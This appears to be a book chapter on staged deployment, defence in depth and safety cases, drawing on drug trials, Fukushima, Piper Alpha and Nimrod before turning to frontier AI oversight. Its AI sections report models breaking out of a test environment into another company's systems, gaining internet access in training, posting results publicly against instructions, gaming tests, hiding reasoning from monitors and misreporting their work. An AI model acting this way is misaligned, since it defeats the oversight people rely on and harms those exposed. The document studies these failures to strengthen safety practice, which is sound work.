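| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 333 |
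| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

These figures overstate what the trial can detect, because they assume that all 3,000 people take the drug and that doctors would recognise a single case as a side effect. Suppose that half take a placebo, and that 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug. If the drug raises that to 1.5 per cent, the researchers can expect about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so they may well dismiss it. Among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks. A large trial can therefore miss a fairly common harm if it also has many other causes.

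After approval, regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and companies and look for illnesses that come up unusually often with one drug. This works best when the illness is otherwise rare. Thalidomide's limb defects were so unusual that a few alert doctors connected them with the drug. Reports are much less useful for heart attacks, which are already common in elderly patients. Regulators also don't know how many cases go unreported, so they may need large sets of health records or another trial. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo.

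### TGN1412

Staged testing also relies on the first stage being reasonably safe. In March 2006 six men nearly died in the first stage of a drug trial in London.

Eight healthy men took part in a trial of TGN1412, six receiving the antibody and two a placebo. The German company TeGenero had designed it to stimulate immune cells called T cells, hoping to treat leukaemia and diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 500 times the volunteers' dose of 0.1.

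According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 08.00 and the sixth at 09.00. Symptoms began one to two hours after each infusion, and by midnight all six were in intensive care. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* states that all six had multiorgan failure. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

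The men had suffered a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many signalling chemicals that the whole body becomes inflamed. People involved in the trial had foreseen this possibility but underestimated its probability. An immunologist writing on TeGenero's headed paper told the ethics committee that the risk was low, "although it cannot be completely excluded". The committee asked how the company had calculated the volunteers' pay and whether it would screen them for tuberculosis and HIV. It didn't ask why eight men would have their infusions within two hours, and neither did the medical assessor at the British drug regulator.

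The low estimate depended heavily on monkeys reacting as people do. Attarwala points to small differences between the human and monkey versions of CD28, the molecule the drug binds to. *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design, mentions differences in how humans and monkeys express CD28, and suggests that researchers had also underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. Scientists worked this out only after the trial.

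Without knowing any of this, the organisers could have protected five of the men by giving the drug to one man and waiting until the next day before treating anyone else. The delays would have extended the work from a morning to about a week. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that an expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, recommended this change for similar trials, with enough time after the first person's dose for a reaction to develop. Researchers now often begin with two people, one on the drug and one on a placebo, so that neither knows which he has.

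The Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify in writing the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next, unless they could show that the risk was low enough to treat several at once. It also wanted any trial with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm to be held in a hospital with full intensive care. Duff's group called for a broader approach to choosing the dose, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. One such approach is to start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect on human cells, rather than from a fraction of the largest dose that was harmless to animals. European regulators added both staggered dosing and this method to their guidance in 2007.

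Staggered dosing would not have prevented the deaths caused by fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study that Attarwala describes, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and an initial examination found no liver damage. During the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the 13th week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued in patients who had already taken it. Five died, and two survived only because of liver transplants.

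### What staging depends on

Staged exposure works when early harm is bounded, visible and representative of later harm.

An early stage limits harm if the people running it can contain even a bad result. Giving the drug TGN1412 to one man at a time would have limited the harm in its trial. A bad reaction to a drug also stays in one body, which is partly why trials suit medicines so well. A new virus can spread, so infecting even a single volunteer could harm others.

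Releasing a technology in stages limits harm if people notice the harm before the next, larger stage begins. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, that number doubles every month, and a harm takes eight months to appear, as thalidomide's did. The app will have 2⁸ × 1,000 = 256,000 users when the first case appears. If the number doubled only every four months, there would be 4,000. A stage should therefore last longer than the harm takes to develop. The pilot study of the drug fialuridine, for example, ended about nine weeks too soon to reveal the drug's harm. Nobody knows how long an unforeseen harm will take to develop, so a company can at best allow for the longest delays it has seen in similar products.

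Early harm is representative of later harm if the first users resemble the later ones in the ways that matter. Patients in drug trials tend to be healthier and take fewer other medicines than the patients who will eventually take the drug. Researchers usually exclude pregnant women to protect them, so a trial is unlikely to reveal that a drug causes birth defects, as thalidomide did. The size of a stage can matter too. A new navigation app may save time for a thousand drivers but cause a traffic jam when a million follow the same advice.

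### Containing recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists were learning to insert DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Even a small experiment might do a lot of harm, because bacteria multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

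In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria genes for toxins, genes for new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They asked for this voluntary moratorium even though nobody had seen such bacteria hurt anyone, and scientists appear to have complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for experiments they guessed were riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment.

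| Level | Laboratory |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice |
| P2 | Restricted entry and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Special ventilation that draws air in from the corridor, and enclosed cabinets for the work |
| P4 | A sealed unit with airlocks, like those for the most dangerous viruses |

As a second barrier, the NIH required researchers to use weakened strains of bacteria for riskier experiments. These strains could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to preserve the inserted DNA in natural conditions. In some cases researchers could choose between a laboratory with stricter containment and a weaker strain.

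The containment levels were based on informed guesses. For example, DNA from monkeys and apes needed stricter containment than DNA from frogs because a virus hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. But a barrier that kept all the bacteria in would also prevent harms that no one had thought of, so nobody had to guess exactly what an escaped bacterium would do.

Researchers then tested whether the guesses were too pessimistic. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists tried to cause the feared accident inside a P4 laboratory. They put DNA from a virus that readily infects mice into *E. coli* and fed the live bacteria to mice, and the mice didn't catch the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and several more times in the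 early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

Critics objected that the scientists had set their own rules. Most of the people at Asilomar hoped to use the technique or worked with people who did. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, as the AEC did over nuclear power, because it paid for much of the research it regulated. Its guidelines bound only the institutions it funded, so private companies could ignore them.

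In the scientists' defence, they raised the alarm about their own work before it had hurt anyone, and few outsiders knew enough to do so. This is a good reason to let scientists identify hazards, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk their neighbours should bear. Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a say in 1976, when the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to look into them. After hearing both sides, the panel largely agreed with the scientists and let the work go ahead under the NIH's rules and a few that the panel added, after a delay of about half a year.

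James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the alarm as an overreaction. Nobody has traced an outbreak to these experiments, so the precautions may not have prevented any harm. But the biologists couldn't have known in 1974 whether the experiments were dangerous, and they found out by running them behind barriers.

### Defence in depth

Under the NIH's guidelines, a dangerous bacterium had to escape the laboratory and then survive outside it before it could cause harm. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, which means building several protective layers so that no single failure causes harm.

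Suppose a system has three independent layers of protection, and each fails one time in ten when challenged. All three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or once in 1,000. Three mediocre layers therefore give quite good protection, and the engineer doesn't need to know every way each could fail.

The calculation changes if one event can disable all the layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let c be the chance of such an event in each challenge and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the chances that the layers fail otherwise. The chance that all three fail is

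P = c + (1 − c)p₁p₂p₃

If c is 2 per cent, P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. That is 21 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.1% |
| Each layer fails one time in 100 instead of one in 10 | 2.0% |
| Add a fourth layer that the common cause also disables | 2.0% |
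| Halve the chance of the common cause | 1.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that the common cause can't disable | 0.21% |

In these examples, adding a fourth layer that also fails one time in ten cuts the risk by nine-tenths if it does not share the weakness of the other three, but barely reduces the risk if it does.

Testing the layers separately won't reveal the problem. An engineer would find that each fails in 11.8 per cent of tests rather than 10, and she might put the difference down to chance. If she multiplied the three results to estimate how often all the layers fail together, she would get 0.16 per cent, which is about 13 times too low. She has to test all the layers at once, or look for things they share, such as a power cable, a supplier or a room.

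### The flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station off from the electricity grid. Three of its six reactors were running, and they shut down as they should. Reactor fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, so pumps have to keep cooling it. The emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the site. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The flood left only one of the station's 13 emergency generators able to supply power. The cores of the three reactors melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

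The station's backup systems had their own backups, but much of the equipment stood in low buildings near the sea. Two of the useless generators had stayed dry, but the flood had ruined the switchboards that should have carried their power. The generator that kept working, at reactor 6, stood on higher ground and used air for cooling instead of seawater, and its switchboard survived. Operators used this generator, the fourth layer in the last row of the table, to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

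The flood also disabled the batteries that powered the instruments at reactors 1 and 2, so for hours operators couldn't tell how much water still covered the fuel. Monitoring failed along with the equipment that the operators needed to monitor, although engineers often count it as a separate layer.

A common cause may be known in advance. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. Much as in the TGN1412 trial, someone had described the danger, but the people in charge thought it too unlikely to act on.

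### A long-running model at OpenAI

AI developers also release products in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that was trained to work on one problem for very long periods without help and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. At an early stage, OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. It paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

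Those evaluations had suited models that work for shorter periods. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would never have approved. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

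This is good evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss, but weaker evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem. The replay covered situations that the company already knew about, so it could show little about failures that hadn't happened yet. OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks the model completed in those weeks, so readers can't use the rule of three to put a limit on the failure rate.

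The early harm wasn't completely bounded either. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only in the company's internal chat. The experiment came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. A training method does no damage, but the company couldn't have taken back a password or a recipe for a weapon either. To bound the harm from a leak, a developer has to keep dangerous information out of the model's reach or stop it from getting out.

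### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a scheme that combines stages with four layers. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation restricts the files, tools and networks that the model can reach. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour so that people or software can step in.

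OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards have to pass a review.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
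| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage, partly because models haven't finished their safety training. It therefore trains frontier models without internet access, behind three nested barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. People don't review every action during training, so software monitors everything the models produce.

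OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is in the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put one in her own program. If the control system breaks down, the models stop. Fukushima's operators could not make their plant safe just by shutting it down, because nuclear fuel stays hot when the power fails. Stopping by default is sensible for research, where it only delays the work. It would suit the hospital's booking agent less well once the clerks had left, because there could be no one to take over the bookings.

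The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. OpenAI now has software stop the work automatically when it detects internet access, without waiting for a person. If a model does something nobody has foreseen, someone may still have to work out what is happening and decide whether to stop it.

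Two days before OpenAI published the scheme, California sued the company over its earlier safeguards. The case concerns an attack in July, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its controls. If the state is right, the people running the research stage, like those running the TGN1412 trial, had reason to expect the danger and hadn't done enough to limit it.

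Internal deployment removes much of the isolation because employees need the model to reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 challenges. Removing one layer raises this to once in 1,000, even if nothing else changes. Before this stage, reviewers therefore have to find that the other layers have become stronger, or that the company can accept more risk in return for what it learns.

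OpenAI will learn less about misuse than about mistakes from its own staff, who are a poor sample of the public because few of them want to make a weapon or rob a bank. Before release, the company tries to find ways the model could be misused by attacking it with automated tools and, for its most capable models, by bringing in outside testers. After release, it investigates suspicious users by combining information from several accounts. That can catch a slow scheme that looks innocent in any one conversation, but some of the harm may already have happened.

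A single cause could still make several of the scheme's layers fail together. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. A change in training could make a model more inclined to cheat and less likely to write that down, which would weaken both alignment and monitoring. If the monitor is an AI model with similar training, it may also share the blind spots of the model it monitors. OpenAI already stages attacks against its own barriers, and it could use them to look for common causes of failure by counting how often an attack that defeats one layer also defeats the next.

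## Making the builder argue that the system is safe

OpenAI's scheme requires a model and its safeguards to pass a review before each new stage, so the reviewers have to decide what would convince them. In several industries, the company under review has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The reviewer judges whether the company has given good enough reasons to go ahead, and doesn't need her own list of everything that could go wrong.

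### Reversing the burden of proof

A regulator can instead write detailed rules, such as requiring a fire extinguisher every 20 metres. An inspector can check that rule with a tape measure, but the regulator can only write rules about dangers she has thought of. If she doesn't know that flour dust can explode, a mill can follow every rule and still have a dust explosion.

A safety case makes the mill's owner look for the dangers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that assumes the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't. If the owner can't make that argument, the mill stays shut, even if the regulator can't name anything wrong with it.

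British regulators often judge the remaining risk by whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The owner must keep adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would do £100 million of damage, and a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The valve would prevent an average of £50,000 of damage a year. The owner should buy it even if it costs £60,000 a year, but could refuse if it costs £5 million a year.

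Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest using ALARP for frontier AI. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would seem infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, which is doubtful because, if the harm is infinite, any cut in its probability is worth an infinite amount and no precaution could cost too much. Before using ALARP, a regulator would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a fixed limit on its probability.

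### A small safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer of the imaginary chatbot will accept 40 points of expected harm a year. A filter has cut the expected harm from malware to 10 points, and wrong drug doses add 15. But nobody has thought of the harm that can build up over months of chats.

The case covers one year of use by adults on the company's own website. The objective is to keep the total at or below 40 points, which the developer divides among three claims. The last column gives a defeater for each claim, meaning a reason the argument could fail.

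| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware adds at most 10 points | In tests, the filter halved the number of requests that produced working malware | The requests came from real attacks on similar chatbots, so real users should do no better | Attackers find new wording. Answer: staff update and retest the filter every week |
| Wrong doses add at most 15 points | Pharmacists checked 2,000 answers | The answers were a random sample from a trial with real users | Users may not name the drug. Answer: the sample included such questions |
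| Everything else adds at most 15 points | Two teams searched for other hazards and found only minor ones | The teams worked separately, so they were unlikely to miss the same serious hazard | Both teams tested single conversations only. **GAP: no answer** |

A defeater may show that a claim is false or that the evidence for it is faulty. It may also show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim, as in the last row. Even if the two teams did their tests perfectly, the tests reveal little about a user who comes back every day for months.

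In the risk register, the missing hazard counted as zero without anybody saying so. A developer who has to argue that the system is safe must claim in writing that everything else adds no more than 15 points. A reviewer can't know that the true figure is 50, but she can see that nothing supports the claim for long use and refuse to accept it.

The developer could fill the gap by studying long conversations. It could also make a smaller claim, for instance that the chatbot is safe enough for 1,000 adults to use for four weeks, which is too short a time for a harm that takes months to develop. The case would expire after those four weeks, and the developer would need a new argument to continue.

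A case for a real system has many more claims, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation. A diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but it can't show whether the claims are true.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that wasn't leak-tight. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing. When the other pump stopped at about 10 p.m., they started the one without the valve. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded.

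The walls around the pumps could resist fire but not a blast. The explosion wrecked the control room, and the fire pumps didn't start because staff had switched them to manual while divers were in the water. About 20 minutes later, a large gas pipe from another platform burst. The disaster killed 167 people, two of them from a rescue boat. Many of the dead had waited in the living quarters for helicopters that couldn't land.

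Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform less than two weeks before the disaster, and Cullen judged the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. A consultant had warned Occidental about the main danger, the damage a prolonged gas fire could do to the platform, but managers thought such a fire too unlikely to need more protection.

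Cullen recommended that the operator of every platform submit a safety case, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal requirement. An operator had to show that it had identified all hazards that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. From November 1995, no platform could operate unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had accepted its case. Under such a rule, Occidental would have had to explain how its workers would survive a gas fire.

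No platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since. This is only weak evidence that the regulations worked, because such disasters were rare before them too. By 1992, companies had produced gas or oil in British waters for about 25 years, with one disaster that killed more than 100 people. If the regulations had done nothing and the rate had stayed at one in 25 years, the chance of no such disaster in the next 33 years would be e^(−33/25), or about 27 per cent.

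Less serious events are more common, so they should be better evidence. Serious leaks of oil and gas fell over the following two decades, but the HSE began its database of leaks only in 1992, so there is no good comparison with earlier years. Other things changed at the same time. For example, operators fitted emergency valves to pipelines, and responsibility for safety moved to the HSE from the government department that also promoted oil production.

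An accepted case also didn't guarantee that the equipment worked. Between 2004 and 2007, the HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them. Safety cases may have helped a lot, but the record isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the valves and the new regulator.

### Nimrod XV230

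On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably leaked into a compartment containing a pipe that carried very hot air.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Another defence company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The case listed the danger of a fire in that part of the aircraft but rated it improbable. When BAE handed over its work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them.

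Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But the RAF had added mid-air refuelling in the 1980s, and the earlier flights couldn't show whether that was safe. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

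The Nimrod safety case didn't follow the method, as supporters of safety cases can point out, but the method may encourage this mistake. Someone whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe has a reason to collect favourable evidence and stop. If companies often do this, a regulator who requires safety cases will receive many bad ones that look thorough.

Haddon-Cave wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who run the system rather than by contractors. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of starting from the conclusion that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them. To remedy what they call "paper safety", Feakins and colleagues propose starting the case when design begins and revising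 it until the system goes out of use. This would help if the revisions could change the design. By the time BAE wrote the Nimrod's case, the hot pipe had been in the aircraft for decades.

### The 2024 proposals and the York critique

In 2024, researchers began to work out what a safety case for frontier AI could look like. Buhl and colleagues thought the simplest argument would be that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. For more dangerous models, a developer could argue that its safeguards would prevent harm, or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause it.

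Their proposal would also test the developer's frontier safety framework. The developer would have to show that it followed the framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, for example why a model just below a capability threshold is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Practitioners may be right, but many of them write safety cases for a living, which could bias their judgment.

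Anthropic published sketches of parts of safety cases the same year. It said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. That would make it hard to follow Haddon-Cave's advice to keep cases short. Anthropic also said that probably nobody could give a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world. Ideally, a case would still put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

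Feakins and colleagues object that the AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In much of the work they reviewed, researchers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Engineers arguing that an airliner is safe cite decisions made throughout its design and manufacture, as well as test results. A similar case for a model would begin before training, for instance with the choice of what to leave out of the training data.

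They also criticise a published template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. In the small case above, this would mean deleting the third column. A reader would know that the filter did well in tests but have no reason to expect it to do as well against real attackers.

Another complaint is that one of the 2024 proposals considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A model with a badly specified goal might do minor harm in one job and enormous harm in another, so Feakins and colleagues ask whether the goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions. A developer that waited until then would ignore the warnings from less harmful failures.

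But their comparison with airliners is limited. An aircraft designer can usually explain how a stronger part makes a failure less likely. An AI developer can record every training decision and still be unable to predict how those decisions will affect the model's behaviour. The records would show that the developer was careful and would help investigators after an accident, but they would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

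Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own case, whose main claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it pursues other aims. For each, they describe controls during development, at release and afterwards. They say these are only two of many possible hazards, so even a perfect argument about both wouldn't establish the main claim.

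### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

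Many of the guidelines concern what a model learns from its scores. A model may find a way to score well without doing the task, such as changing the test that checks its work, and training would then reward cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review training tasks for such loopholes. It also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, a model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning to get a better score, and people who monitor that reasoning would miss the cheating.

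IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports other guidelines, under which several senior managers should review each safety case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them should be able to veto the run. The quality of the case would count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for training. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

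According to thezvi's outline of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI also wants staff to write dissents, or pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain what went wrong. This is a sensible remedy for the Nimrod problem, because it makes some of the authors look for reasons to reject their own conclusion.

The guidelines partly address the York critique, since they call for a safety case before training is finished. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. Feakins and colleagues complained that earlier proposals were mostly about release, so OpenAI has worked on the neglected part of the process without connecting it to the rest.

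On 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. Seven weeks earlier it had described them as something to build towards, so calling its documents safety cases doesn't by itself show that they meet the standard it had in mind. The capability limits it proposed twelve days later would extend the burden of proof to the whole industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

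### Claims that lack evidence

The simplest argument from 2024, that a system is incapable of causing serious harm, no longer works for some models and some harms. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it can't argue that Astra is incapable of a serious one. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't attempt an attack. Developers can get some evidence about safeguards by attacking them, but claims about what a model will attempt are much harder to support.

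OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine four such claims about subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the claims. The table paraphrases them and gives the main gap in the evidence for each.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | A way to predict what a model learns from its scores |
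| Strong tests don't provoke subversion | Proof that the model didn't recognise the tests |
| Models haven't attempted subversion in internal use | A measure of how many attempts the monitors miss |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Examples of natural subversion on which to try the monitors |

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitors. As with the program that marked the chatbot's answers, a clean record means much less if the monitors miss most attempts. Researchers can estimate the share they catch by training a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors detect it, but a model that became subversive without anyone intending it might hide its reasoning better.

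Tests can refute a claim that a system is aligned more easily than they can establish it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. That was good evidence against release, but a better score would have been weaker evidence for it, because the model might have behaved well only during the tests. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, raised this worry after leaving the company, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

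### Hazards the author has not thought of

The main objection to safety cases is that an author can argue only about hazards she has thought of. British law required oil companies to identify "all hazards" that could cause a major accident, but a company can't prove that it has done so. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the list of remaining risks should be complete, but thezvi worries about relying on such lists. He thinks following every guideline would be a big improvement but wouldn't make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

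The formula from Ord and colleagues shows how serious the objection is. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative case where the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 10⁻⁷. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the list leaves out a serious hazard, which would cause such an event once in 1,000 years. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ to the yearly chance, a hundred times the limit. To bring this down to the limit, she would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that no such hazard is missing. Nobody could reasonably be that sure about a new kind of model, so a safety case can't support such a strict limit by working through a list of hazards.

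Supporters can reply that a written case lets outsiders challenge its assumptions. Buhl and colleagues expect a case to help outsiders spot weaknesses in a developer's risk assessment. A reviewer can spot a weakness without thinking of the missing hazard. The chatbot's reviewer, for example, could notice that both teams tested only single conversations.

The reply is stronger when the argument is about a barrier. If a model in training can't reach the internet, it can't cause any harm that requires the internet, including harms that nobody has described. Reviewers can test this claim by trying to reach the internet from inside the training environment. When a model gained internet access on 20 September, that proved the claim false without anyone having to list what a model might do online. But the company can no longer use this argument once it releases a model with internet access.

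The reply is weakest for assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. A developer who has seen only short conversations might not think to write "single conversations only", and a reviewer with the same experience might not ask about it. The reply also depends on a reviewer who can see the evidence and whose objections the company has to answer. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but its safety case was still accepted.

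A case can also state when it lapses. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that lapses if further training uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. The chatbot's developer could add that its case lapses if anyone reports a serious harm that the case doesn't mention, because such a report would cast doubt on the claim about "everything else". thezvi suggests that a model's attempt to do something harmful should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. With that rule, the developer could find out that its case was wrong before anyone got hurt.

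## Learning from accidents and near misses

Once a failure has happened, builders can add it to their list even if nobody predicted it. They can learn with the least harm from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose the hospital's booking agent erases a clinic's whole list one evening, and a clerk restores it from a backup before any patient misses an appointment. The hospital has discovered a hazard, and the only harm was an evening of extra work. Patients elsewhere benefit only if the clerk's news reaches someone who can change the agent.

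### Six steps from an event to a repair

| Step | At the hospital | What it needs | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The clerk notices the empty list | Somebody, or some software, watching | The backup restores the list automatically and nobody sees |
| Report | She tells the safety manager | Somebody to tell, and no fear of punishment | She worries that people will blame her |
| Investigate | Staff trace the loss to a tool that runs any command | Logs, time and access | They find one odd message from a patient and stop there |
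| Share | The hospital warns others that use the agent | A way to reach strangers and rivals | The supplier fears for its sales |
| Change the design | The supplier replaces the tool | Money and authority | The supplier adds a warning to the manual |
| Check the change | A tester tries to make the new agent erase a list | A test of this failure and similar ones | Everyone assumes that the repair worked |

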